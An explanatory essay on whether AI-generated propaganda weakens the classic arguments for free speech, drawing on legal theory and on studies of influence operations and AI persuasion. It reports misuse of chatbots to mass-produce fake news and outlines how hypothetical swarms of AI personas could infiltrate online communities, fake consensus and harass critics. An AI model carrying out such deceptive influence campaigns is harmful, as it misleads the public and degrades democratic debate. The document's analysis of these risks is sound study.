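# AI, cheap propaganda and the case for free speech

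## What propaganda costs and why free speech is defended

Propaganda is organised communication that aims to move a public towards the sender's ends. For most of its history, it took many people to write, print, broadcast and distribute it. In the 2020s, large language models became able to do much of the writing. These are AI systems, trained on text, that write and converse, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Related systems make pictures, voices and video, and all of these systems together are usually called generative AI. Governments, parties and private firms now run campaigns with these tools. This change affects the old debate about free speech in law and philosophy, because the standard arguments for free speech all predate machines that write, and most depend partly on facts about how people form beliefs.

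The Internet Research Agency of St Petersburg ran the best-known propaganda campaign of the older, labour-heavy kind. American prosecutors charged it in February 2018 with conspiring to interfere in US politics, including the 2016 presidential election, in an indictment reprinted in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*. Prosecutors said the agency employed hundreds of people and did much of its work at 55 Savushkina Street, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. By July 2016 more than eighty of the staff worked on the American project. They wrote in day and night shifts to suit US time zones, and the agency circulated lists of American holidays so that staff posing as Americans could post suitable material on those days. These are allegations, but they are consistent with the account of a former employee, who described four floors with ten rooms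 on each and about twenty people writing in every room in WTOP's *Tale of a Troll* (2018).

Estimates of the operation's cost vary widely. The prosecutors put the budget at over $1.25 million a month in September 2016, or about $15 million a year at that rate. That money paid for all of "Project Lakhta", which also targeted Russians and other foreign audiences. A separate U.S. Department of Justice complaint likewise describes only some of the activity as aimed at the United States. According to Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017), the Russian outlet RBC estimated salaries at close to $1 million a year, plus $200,000 for social media adverts and for hiring activists in America. RBC's figure is so much lower that it probably covers only the American desk.

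Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes propaganda campaigns that the company found among users of its AI model, Claude. Some involved very few people. One person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh ran a script called "fake_news_3.py", which on each run asked Claude for 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The person collected at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, and used a second script to schedule the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. In France, an advertising agency called LKM Company used a single Claude account to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages.

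The St Petersburg staff had also built audiences, and many of their Facebook and Instagram groups had grown to hundreds of thousands of followers. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached people beyond the accounts that carried them. Most of the French articles drew little visible response, though Anthropic also cut that network off early. One person with a model can produce text on a scale that once took a staff, but it is much less clear that they can change as many minds, and even less clear what that would mean for free speech if they could.

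### Propaganda, persuasion and deceit

The definition of propaganda at the top is neutral and covers true and false claims, for good causes and bad. In everyday use, the word is an insult that people apply to whatever the other side says. Persuasion is broader than propaganda and includes any attempt to use communication to change what somebody believes or does. Disinformation is narrower, because the content must be false or misleading and the person spreading it must know that. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign, usually with a hidden sponsor, to shape what a public believes, says or does. In an early 2023 forecast published with outside researchers, OpenAI defined influence operations more narrowly, as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions.

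Propaganda can be true. Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026) traces how a Bucharest opinion poll about Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's last communist ruler, reached Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used Claude to turn Romanian-language news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. An article that reports every percentage correctly is still propaganda if the outlet chose that poll over the month's others because the result suits the Russian state. The same editor also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 election, which is disinformation.

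Persuasion can be honest even when it is crude, anonymous and furious. In 1918 a group of Russian immigrants in the United States circulated two leaflets against the sending of American troops to Russia, and a court sentenced them to twenty years in prison. The National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* reprints the Supreme Court opinions in the case. Justice John Clarke, who wrote for the majority that upheld the convictions, applied the word "propaganda" to the leaflets, one of which had applied it to the government's case for war. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who dissented, thought the defendants' creed was ignorant and immature but saw no reason to doubt that they held it honestly.

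These distinctions matter when someone proposes a rule, because a rule against falsehood would not cover the Ceaușescu poll and a rule against propaganda would cover the leaflets.

### The four costs of changing a mind

OpenAI's forecast divided an AI-run influence operation into steps: a model has to exist, the propagandist has to get access to it, the content has to be distributed, and it has to affect someone. The aim was to find where a developer, platform or government could intervene. A slightly different division works better for counting costs.

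A propaganda campaign must first make its content, such as texts, pictures, videos and invented biographies. It must then distribute that content through accounts, websites, printing presses or transmitters. Distribution does not guarantee exposure, which is a person seeing or hearing the message, because a post can stay on a public page for years without anyone seeing it. To gain exposure, a campaign buys adverts, builds a following, or gets the story into an outlet that people already read. The final step is acceptance, which means that a person exposed to the message believes it or acts on it, and would not have done so otherwise.

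Acceptance differs from the rest in that it shows up mostly as a rate and only partly as a bill. Researchers measure it with the persuasion effect: the difference in opinion or action, in percentage points, between people who got a message and a comparable group who did not. The cost of one changed mind is then

(making + distribution + winning exposure) ÷ (people exposed × persuasion effect).

In an invented example, a campaign spends $20,000 on content, $10,000 on accounts and websites and $70,000 on adverts. A million people see the message, and it shifts opinion by one percentage point, which is 10,000 changed minds at $10 each. If a language model writes the content for free, the total cost falls to $80,000, or $8 per changed mind. That is a 20% saving, even though the cost of writing has fallen to zero. If the public also becomes a little warier of what it reads online and the effect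 falls to 0.8 percentage points, the campaign changes only 8,000 minds, and the cost returns to $10 each.

If content makes up a share *s* of the total bill and becomes *k* times cheaper, the new bill is 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the old one. With *s* at a fifth, as in the example, no value of *k* can bring the bill below 80 per cent. If all the salaries in RBC's estimate count as content, *s* is five-sixths, and a hundredfold fall in the cost of content would cut a $1.2 million budget to about $210,000. That surely overstates the saving, because the salaries paid for more than writing. The same staff ran the accounts, studied American political groups online and kept their followers interested, which is distribution and exposure work. The size of the saving depends heavily on how much of the bill is really content, which is a factual question.

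AI may also cut the cost of the later stages. AI agents, which are models set up to carry out many steps by themselves, can handle distribution by opening accounts and posting. The New York Times found groups in China, Iran and Israel using them to run thousands of social media bots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Cheap content can also increase exposure if a campaign writes fifty versions of a story and keeps promoting the one that people share. It could make propaganda more persuasive too, if a message tailored to one reader works better than a message for everybody. But every rival campaign has the same tools, and the public has no more time than before to read what they produce.

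Several recent campaigns have struggled to reach an audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes a Russia-linked group that used ChatGPT to build a whole research institute, with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Its posts reached few people. Among the nine influence campaigns that Anthropic described, the ones with the widest genuine reach were distributed by state media over FM radio, shortwave, satellite and global television. Those broadcasters already had an audience, and the other campaigns did not reach one as large by publishing in volume.

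There is less evidence on acceptance. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether such campaigns change public opinion. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, say that Russian operations now rarely aim to change beliefs and mostly aim to change what people talk about. They were introducing two researchers who had tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. For a campaign like that, success at the last stage means changing what people talk about, which an opinion survey could miss.

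### Six arguments for free speech

People who agree that speech should be free often disagree about why. Their reasons don't all depend on the same facts, so cheaper persuasion could weaken one argument for free speech without affecting another.

The oldest of the six in its modern form is John Stuart Mill's, in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that whoever silences an opinion claims to be certain that it is wrong, and that nobody is entitled to that certainty because people are fallible. The silenced opinion may be true, or it may hold a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wrong, people who never have to defend the accepted view forget the grounds for it and recite it as dogma. (The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank sceptical of heavy regulation, counts these as four grounds in its 2026 comments to the Federal Trade Commission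 by splitting the last in two.) In the same chapter, Mill dismissed the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution as a pleasant falsehood. But he did need contrary opinion to sharpen the people who meet it, and he said they should hear it from those who actually believe it and defend it in earnest. A model can generate a thousand objections that nobody holds. If most of the dissent a person meets is of that sort, or if there is too much to think through, Mill's reason for expecting discussion to improve judgement is open to question.

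Holmes's 1919 dissent in the leaflet case is the source of the "marketplace of ideas", the claim that truth is best found by letting ideas compete without official selection. In the text that the National Constitution Center gives, Holmes reasons that people who realize how often time has overturned beliefs others fought for will be slow to trust present certainties, including the government's, and will want some test other than authority. His test is whether an idea can win acceptance in a "free trade in ideas". This can be a test of truth only if acceptance depends at least partly on the idea's merits, and not mainly on who repeats it most often or through the most fake speakers.

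Holmes also wrote that nobody could suppose "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" would present any immediate danger to the war effort. He was surely right about the two leaflets in front of him. But they were harmless partly because there were few of them and the people who wrote them had no good way to make many more. An unknown man with a language model and a thousand accounts can now spread many copies of a leaflet that may be just as silly.

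Eight years later, Justice Louis Brandeis defended free speech as a remedy for bad ideas. Anita Whitney had helped to organise a branch of the Communist Party in California, and the Supreme Court upheld her conviction. Brandeis agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California*. He argued that bad doctrine does harm by persuading people, so discussion can undo the harm by persuading them back. Suppression also does harm, he wrote, because fear breeds repression and repression breeds hate. Where there is time to expose a falsehood, he concluded, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence", and only an emergency justifies anything stronger. This remedy is now called counterspeech. The Supreme Court relied on it again in 2012 in *United States v. Alvarez*, where a plurality of the justices wrote that the remedy for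 false speech is true speech. That case concerned one man's lie about holding the Medal of Honor, which anyone could check.

Brandeis defended counterspeech on a factual condition, "If there be time". Counterspeech also has to reach roughly the same people who saw the falsehood, and someone has to be able to afford to produce it. When a false story costs almost nothing to produce and a careful rebuttal takes a journalist a day, those conditions could fail even though nobody has silenced anyone. They could also become easier to meet if the same AI systems write rebuttals.

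Brandeis had already made the argument from self-government when he called public discussion a political duty and an inert people the greatest menace to freedom. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn developed it in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948). He argued that the citizens of a democracy are its rulers and need to hear whatever bears on their decisions, so an official who screens what they hear takes part of the decision away from them. His model was the New England town meeting, where a moderator gives people the floor in turn and stops them when they wander off the subject. Nobody has a right to speak for as long as they like on any subject they like. But the moderator may not refuse to let a view be heard because it is wrong or dangerous, since the voters would then decide without having heard it.

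In a town meeting, though, attendance is limited and people know each other. Meiklejohn's argument depends on voters knowing roughly who is talking, and on there being enough quiet for each relevant view to be heard. Fake accounts undermine the first condition, and flooding, which means drowning out other speech by volume instead of forbidding it, would undermine the second without any censor. Of the six arguments, this one leaves the most room for what lawyers call content-neutral rules, which govern the time, volume, manner or source of speech regardless of what the speaker says.

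T. M. Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) bases the case for free speech on the listener rather than the voter. Scanlon's premise is that a legitimate state may hold only those powers that citizens could accept while still seeing themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. The state therefore may not, he argued, ban speech on the grounds that it would lead people to false beliefs or convince them that a harmful act was worth doing. He later came to think this principle too rigid, but the idea behind it has lasted. American courts have separately recognised a right to receive speech as well as to speak.

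This defence of free speech assumes that speech gives the listener something to weigh. Scanlon's theory protects a message much less if it bypasses the listener's judgement, but it is hard to tell such messages from those that appeal to it. When a machine poses as a human stranger and has read everything the listener ever posted, its argument still consists of reasons, but the listener weighs them with a false idea of who is offering them and why. The defence therefore depends partly on the factual question of whether AI persuasion works mainly by supplying arguments and facts or mainly by some less respectable means.

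In *Free Speech: A Philosophical Enquiry* (1982), Frederick Schauer defends free speech without assuming that truth will win or that listeners are wise. He accepts that some speech does harm and has little value, and that an ideal judge could identify and ban it. In practice, though, governments would decide what to ban. They make mistakes about truth like everyone else, and unlike most people they have a standing interest in silencing critics. Schauer therefore argues that denying governments this power will protect some worthless speech but still work better over time than trusting them with it. The twenty-year sentences for two leaflets illustrate the kind of danger he describes. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws on what social media platforms may leave out. In the passage that ICLE quotes, the Court conceded that the private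 marketplace of ideas is imperfect but called government efforts to rebalance it "a worse proposal".

The case for free speech is a comparison between the damage from harmful speech that the law permits and the damage from governments that choose badly what to forbid. Cheap persuasion might increase the first. It might also increase the second, because the governments making those choices can buy the same tools. Anthropic counted governments and state media among those behind the campaigns it shut down.

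## The view that cheap persuasion weakens the case for free speech

A number of scholars, most of them American lawyers, think that speech can now do much of the damage that people used to fear from censors. They still want speech to be free. But they doubt that a rule against government censorship is enough to secure that, and some of them think the rule has become too strict. Their argument goes roughly like this:

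1. The main legal protections for speech took shape when it was expensive to address the public and listeners had attention to spare.
2. Speaking is now nearly free, and attention is scarce.
3. When attention is scarce, people can silence a speaker by burying or hounding them with other speech.
4. A rule that only stops the state from censoring therefore no longer secures what people wanted from it, which was a public able to hear and weigh what matters.

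Most of this argument comes from *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2018), an essay that Columbia law professor Tim Wu first published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Later writers have added AI to it, and they disagree about what the law should do.

### From scarce speech to scarce attention

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It dates from 1791, but courts made little use of it until after the prosecutions of the First World War, including the leaflet case in which Holmes dissented. According to Wu, the law that grew out of those cases assumes that few people will go to the trouble of addressing the public, that listeners have the time and interest to take in what they say, and that the main danger to debate is a government that jails speakers or bans publications.

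Wu points out that Woodrow Wilson's administration also ran a propaganda agency, which most histories of these cases leave out. The agency, the Committee on Public Information, had over 150,000 employees and pressed newspapers to print its material. The judges who came to object to the prosecutions left the agency alone, although Wu thinks it probably influenced wartime speech more than the prosecutions did. If he is right, the law had a gap even when speech was expensive, and cheap speech has made it much wider, so "obsolete" is not quite the right word for the law.

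The economist Herbert Simon anticipated this problem in 1971, when he pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. The internet has made information abundant, and Wu writes that "if it was once hard to speak, it is now hard to be heard". Platforms earn their money by selling users' attention to advertisers, and they compete for that attention with feeds fitted to each person's tastes.

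Eugene Volokh, another law professor, had predicted the abundance in 1995. He called it "cheap speech" and expected it to make the media more democratic and diverse. Richard Hasen, a scholar of election law, took the phrase for his book *Cheap Speech* (2022) but gave it a second meaning. He defined it as speech that costs little to produce and is "often of markedly low social value" (quoted in Kosseff, *Confronting Misinformation in the Age of Cheap Speech*, 2022).

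Hasen uses the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain why a fall in the price of speech would also lower its quality. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price, so the owners of sound cars stop selling and mostly lemons are left. Likewise, if voters cannot tell a reported story from an invented one, a newspaper struggles to recover the cost of its reporting, while whoever invented the other story has hardly any costs to recover. In *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us* (2022), Hasen repeats the book's warning against assuming that the marketplace of ideas corrects itself. He has also argued that the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 would almost certainly not have happened if today's polarised politics had been combined with the media of the 1950s.

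Guy Charles, who reviewed the book, replied that the problem may be demand. Akerlof's buyers all want a good car, but many voters may want a story that suits their side, and better information about quality won't change what they pick. Marshall (2022), in *Cheap Speech, Freedom of Speech, and the War Against Disinformation*, likewise argues that people often come to the marketplace of ideas for affirmation or entertainment. He wants the Supreme Court to stop claiming, as it did in *Alvarez*, that true speech is the remedy for false speech. He accepts that there may still be good reasons to protect some lies, such as the danger of letting the government decide what is true. So he abandons Holmes's and Brandeis's arguments but keeps something close to Schauer's. His point is also a problem for Hasen, because if people want comforting falsehoods, somebody would probably have sold them even when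 publishing cost more.

### Silencing people without a censor

Sometimes people suppress speech by harassing the speaker. The American writer Lindy West received a flood of abuse, much of it about rape, whenever she published a controversial column, and she eventually quit Twitter. Wu traces organised harassment of this kind to Russia, where groups with concealed state backing used paid staff and volunteers to attack journalists and other critics.

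Flooding targets the audience instead. Wu cites the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. The comments are meant to change the subject, mostly by cheering for China or its revolutionary history, and they avoid arguing with the government's critics.

Suppose 1,000 posts go up each day, 50 of them critical of the government, and a reader sees 20 at random. On average, she sees one critical post a day. If the government adds 9,000 cheerful posts a day about other things, she sees one critical post every ten days, even though nobody has deleted a post or changed her mind. But this example depends heavily on the assumption that she sees posts at random. Platforms select posts they expect people to look at, so dull government posts might barely reach her, while lively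 ones might crowd out criticism more than the arithmetic suggests.

The First Amendment would give American critics little help against any of this. Courts apply it only to acts of the state, not to those of private mobs or foreign governments, and lawyers have long assumed that it doesn't stop the American government from making propaganda. Wu would like courts to hold officials responsible when they direct, fund or encourage private attacks on their critics, which would extend free speech law. But he also wants courts to give legislatures wide latitude to protect listeners, including by protecting some speakers from others, which would begin to loosen the existing rule. He quotes Meiklejohn's demand that "everything worth saying shall be said" and adds that people must also hear it to some meaningful degree.

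### How a swarm counterfeits agreement

The Russian and Chinese operations that Wu describes needed a great many people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how swarms of AI agents could replace them. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms. They work towards a shared goal while varying what they write and adjusting as people respond. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, and investigators could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike.

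In a hypothetical swarm operation, one operator sets a goal for several thousand AI personas. The software maps the communities that matter for that goal, perhaps a fishing forum, a church group and a left-wing politics channel. The personas join them and make small talk in the local slang for weeks. They try many wordings of the message and keep the ones that get a response. Then they start posting the same opinion in all of these communities, and they like and share one another's posts. A real member of the fishing forum now sees people who seem to have nothing in common reach the same conclusion.

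It is reasonable to treat other people's agreement as evidence. If ten people judge a claim independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, each "true" verdict multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten such verdicts multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a reader who began at even odds should end at about 58 to 1. But if one operator wrote all ten verdicts and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they provide no evidence, and the reader's odds should stay even. Schroeder and colleagues likewise note that the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a crowd's pooled judgement can beat an expert's, holds only if the crowd's members judge independently.

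Suspicion protects the reader from fake crowds, but it also means she learns less from real ones. Suppose she allows a 1 per cent chance that all ten accounts belong to such an operator. Ten real people of this kind would all call a true claim true only about six times in a thousand, so fakery is the more likely explanation for unanimous agreement. The ten verdicts therefore move her only from even odds to about 1.6 to 1 that the claim is true, even if all ten people are real and honest. Unanimity is an extreme case, but in general a small risk of fake crowds makes real ones much less informative.

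A swarm therefore fakes the acceptance that Holmes wanted to use as a test of truth. It can also work on readers who aren't reasoning carefully. Park (2024), in *A Marketplace (Failure) of Ideas*, cites Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which group pressure led people to go along with a majority, and research showing that people find a statement truer after hearing it repeatedly.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass people with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to each reply, so the target may leave public life before anyone can prove that the campaign was fake. They worry that once people assume that much of what they read comes from machines, some would retreat into private groups and others would trust only famous or verified accounts. Ordinary people would then lose much of the audience the internet gave them.

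The paper presents these harms as conditional and concedes that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. The researchers answer that humans ran that operation, and that AI can remove the human limits on cost, speed and experimentation. This is a reason to expect swarms to have more effect, but it isn't evidence that they do.

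The researchers think honest groups would be at a disadvantage even if they ran swarms of their own, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, and because honest groups can't impersonate or deceive people without ceasing to be honest.

### Restricting content, or only volume and identity

Even a legislature that accepted all of this might be unable to act on it. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current American doctrine protects most AI-made political falsehood, and that most laws on how platforms moderate posts are probably unconstitutional. On Mei's reading, the Supreme Court once cared mainly about keeping information in circulation, but since the 1970s it has cared more about the autonomy of editors. Once a court regards a platform's choice to remove, rank or label a post as an editor's choice, it will presume that any law dictating that choice is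 unconstitutional, whether a state orders platforms to remove more posts or fewer. Mei fears that free speech law is turning into "a generalized veto on governance itself" and wants a new theory built around communications infrastructure, automated production and concentrated power.

Mei's article, however, opens with a list of Trump administration actions since January 2025, such as barring the Associated Press from press events and starting deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over online speech. These are traditional threats to free speech, from the state. Private flooding may be dangerous too, but these examples count against any version of the argument in which the government is no longer a main danger.

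Some people who hold this view conclude that the law should restrict certain false or manipulative content. Hasen proposes a narrow ban on lies about when, where and how people vote, which deliberately leaves out claims that an election is "rigged" or "stolen". For most other material, he prefers disclosure of who paid for it and labels on altered videos. Park would go further and change how judges review laws that restrict speech because of its content. American courts now presume that such a law is invalid and uphold it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Park wants them to ask how much the law harms speech, how important its aim is, how far it would achieve that aim, and whether a milder measure would do. His test case is a ban on deepfakes that are made by foreign states and likely to cause substantial harm. He grants that officials might enforce the ban selectively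 and that Americans would lose some foreign speech they have a right to hear, but he thinks it would be justified.

The more modest conclusion is that people should stay free to say what they like, while the law deals with volume, fake identity and the power of platforms. Most of Wu's suggestions fit this view. Platforms might have a duty to police fake users and remove propaganda bots, and the law might stop them from knowingly taking foreign governments' money to influence American elections. He also cites *Kovacs v. Cooper*, a 1940s case about a city's ban on trucks that blared messages through loudspeakers. The Court reasoned that a passer-by can refuse a pamphlet but people at home could not escape the noise, and Wu wonders whether an email inbox is now like a home in this way. He does not want a "fairness doctrine" for social media, like the duty American broadcasters once had to cover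 public issues fairly, because he thinks it would be too hard to run and too easy to manipulate, but he thinks Congress should be allowed to try one.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination and ignore the content of posts, so that nobody has to decide what is true. They also suggest ways for people to prove they are human while posting anonymously, and rules that stop platforms from earning revenue from content that swarms spread. Dawood (2025) argues in *First Amendment Governance* that the underlying problem is that courts protect listeners from the state but leave them exposed to a few very large companies. Dawood's remedies are mainly disclosure rules and public pressure, but they include a narrow ban on false election speech, so one writer can hold parts of both conclusions.

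An essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026 takes a different approach to fake crowds. It proposes that courts first ask whether a message has a human speaker at all, based on how much a person contributed to it and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tidy an article would count as a speaker. A campaign worker who gives an AI swarm a broad aim and lets it write thousands of messages would not, and a legislature could then restrict those messages whether they were true or false.

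Neither conclusion would do much about the case that troubles Hasen most, which is Donald Trump's repeated claim, made under his own name, that the 2020 election had been stolen. A rule against fake accounts wouldn't cover that claim, and Hasen deliberately excludes it from his ban on false speech. The modest remedies also carry risks for speech. Software can flag real grassroots campaigns as coordinated, and identity checks could expose whistleblowers and dissidents, such as the immigrants who circulated leaflets in 1918.

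### The facts the view depends on

Much of the disagreement is about facts. For the view to hold, most of the following would have to be true:

- AI has made convincing text and convincing fake people much cheaper than the human labour they replace.
- The extra material reaches people and takes attention from something better. Dawood accepts recent evidence that most users in North America and Europe see less misinformation than many accounts suggest.
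- Fake agreement changes what people believe or do, and by enough to matter.
- Counterspeech cannot keep up, even with AI's help.
- Flooding and harassment silence people on a scale that bears comparison with what censors did.
- For the modest conclusion, platforms or regulators can tell a fake crowd from a real one without silencing too many real people. For the stronger one, officials can pick out harmful falsehoods without using the power against their critics.

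## The view that the case for free speech stands or grows stronger

Two groups of writers think the case for free speech still holds despite cheap persuasion, but they disagree about why. The sceptics, mostly researchers who study how media affect people, think AI changes little. False stories were cheap and plentiful before chatbots, and these researchers see no sign that the public wants more of them. The civil libertarians, mostly lawyers, think cheap speech changes a good deal, much of it for the better, because people with little money can now do things that only publishers and political parties could once afford. They worry less about cheap speech itself than about the powers officials will claim in order to control it.

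### Why more false stories may not mean more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) set out the sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, within a year of ChatGPT's release. They argued that producing more false content reaches more readers only if such content was scarce before, or if some people wanted it and couldn't get it. Neither seems to be true. Anyone who wants to read that an election was stolen can do so for free, and many such posts already go unnoticed. Heavy consumers of this material have the same access to it as everyone else, but they trust institutions less or are stronger partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

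Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), where they responded directly to the flooding argument. They say most people get their political news from a few sources they trust. If a reader follows the same two news outlets every day, 9,000 extra posts by strangers do not displace the news she reads. They accept that flooding is a concern where people are unsure whom to trust and have little control over what they see. That exception could be fairly wide, since someone who gets news through a social media feed has less control over it than a newspaper subscriber.

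The sceptics also doubt that better-made falsehoods would do much more damage. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades but often don't use it, because a real photograph with a false caption is enough to deceive people. The source tends to matter more than the production quality, so a shaky phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a flawless one shared by a stranger. AI can also improve honest journalism. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation.

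That figure is so large because misleading items are rare. If a typical reader sees 98 reliable items for every 2 misleading ones, and AI makes the reliable ones 1 per cent more convincing, the misleading ones would have to become 49 per cent more convincing to cancel that out. For a reader on the fringe, who sees 40 misleading items in every 100, an increase of 1.5 per cent would be enough. The estimate is therefore reassuring about the average reader but much less so about the small group who read most of the false material and can still do serious harm. The sceptics would reply that these people were looking for such material anyway.

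Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes synthetic content as prevalent across most social media sites and online platforms, so it has become harder to say that most people see little AI content of any kind. But much of this content is meant to attract attention or rank high in search results, and it need not be false or political. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading, in which the AI-made posts were more likely than the others to be entertainment.

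### How the sceptics have changed their argument

Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries. In India, researchers found AI content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. In the United States, AI featured in about 6 per cent of the election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked. These counts miss AI content that nobody recognised, and AI-generated text is especially easy to miss. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but leaves room for subtle ones.

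The sceptics have conceded more on persuasion. In 2023 they called it unproven that AI would write more persuasive personalised messages, and entirely speculative that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them. Later experiments showed that chatbots could shift voters' opinions by large amounts. Altay told New Scientist, in a remark reprinted by Brewminate, that these effects were "much bigger" than those of classic political campaigns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

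Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts these results and calls persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory. He now describes being persuasive as the easy part, and getting people's attention and then changing a view they already hold as the hard parts. In 2023 the sceptics relied on both weak persuasion and scarce attention, but their case now depends much more on scarce attention.

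The best recent evidence for this view is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment that randomly split 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla points out that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to them probably overstate the danger.

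A shift of 1 point can still matter. If the owner of a chatbot with 100 million users got the same result with all of them, a million people would change their answer. The owner would pay almost nothing for their attention because they came to the chatbot on their own, an advantage an outside propagandist doesn't have. The result is therefore more reassuring about troll farms than about companies that run popular chatbots, or governments that can give those companies orders.

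Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that public opinion will remain hard to change durably at scale. Pan also helped produce the estimate of 448 million fabricated Chinese comments that Wu relies on, so a researcher can take flooding seriously and still doubt that AI will transform public opinion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible outside experiments, and he finds no evidence of them.

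Most of the sceptics' data comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and they say effects could be larger elsewhere. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon raises a separate worry that people may lose trust in governments and news organisations if these use AI carelessly, even if propaganda doesn't change any votes.

The sceptics' evidence also only partly supports the defence of free speech that Holmes and Brandeis made. If most messages change few minds, then most true messages change few minds too. Simon and Altay report that fact-checking reliably reduces false beliefs but has a negligible influence on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. But they think people respond to strong arguments and to sources that have earned their trust, which is roughly what a marketplace of ideas needs. On this view, AI has done little damage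 to the marketplace, though the marketplace may never have worked as well as the judges hoped.

### The argument from past panics

Sceptics and civil libertarians also appeal to history. They say that the alarm over earlier media turned out to be exaggerated, and that the alarm over AI looks much the same, so it is probably exaggerated too. Simon and Altay mention the fear that radio would allow mass manipulation of opinion and the later fear that Photoshop would make real photographs indistinguishable from fakes. They borrow the psychologist Amy Orben's phrase "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", which describes how the public and its institutions overreact to each new technology. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the American think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) cites a Supreme Court opinion that describes similar panics over dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books and video games.

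Simon and Altay argue that the present alarm is of this kind by explaining how it could have arisen without much evidence. People tend to believe that others are easier to fool than they are themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. AI companies have a commercial reason not to deny that their products are powerful. Politicians want to be seen doing something, and bold predictions attract more coverage than cautious ones. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, quotes the remark and says that research did not support the fear-driven account of AI in the 2024 elections.

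The obvious objection is that some past alarms were right. The argument depends on which cases it includes, and people remember the silly alarms more easily than the sound ones. Barthold's examples are also mostly forms of entertainment that adults feared would corrupt the young, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a government or a party gains a powerful new way to reach the public. Radio is a better test, because governments used it for propaganda and researchers have measured some of the results.

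The sceptics' own account raises a further difficulty. Simon and Altay write that societies coped with earlier technologies through education, regulation, social norms and innovation. If regulation helped make radio manageable, then those who demanded it may have been right to be alarmed, even though the worst never happened. Simon and Altay partly accept this, saying that concern about AI may itself have done some good and that overreacting to its risks may on average do less harm than underreacting.

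### Who gains when speech is cheap

Volokh made the hopeful case in "Cheap Speech and What It Will Do" (1995), before most people were online. He expected readers to choose their own mix of news and entertainment, and publishers and bookshops to lose much of their power over what people could read. According to Hasen's summary on Election Law Blog, he also thought courts would no longer need special speech rules based on the scarcity of broadcast channels.

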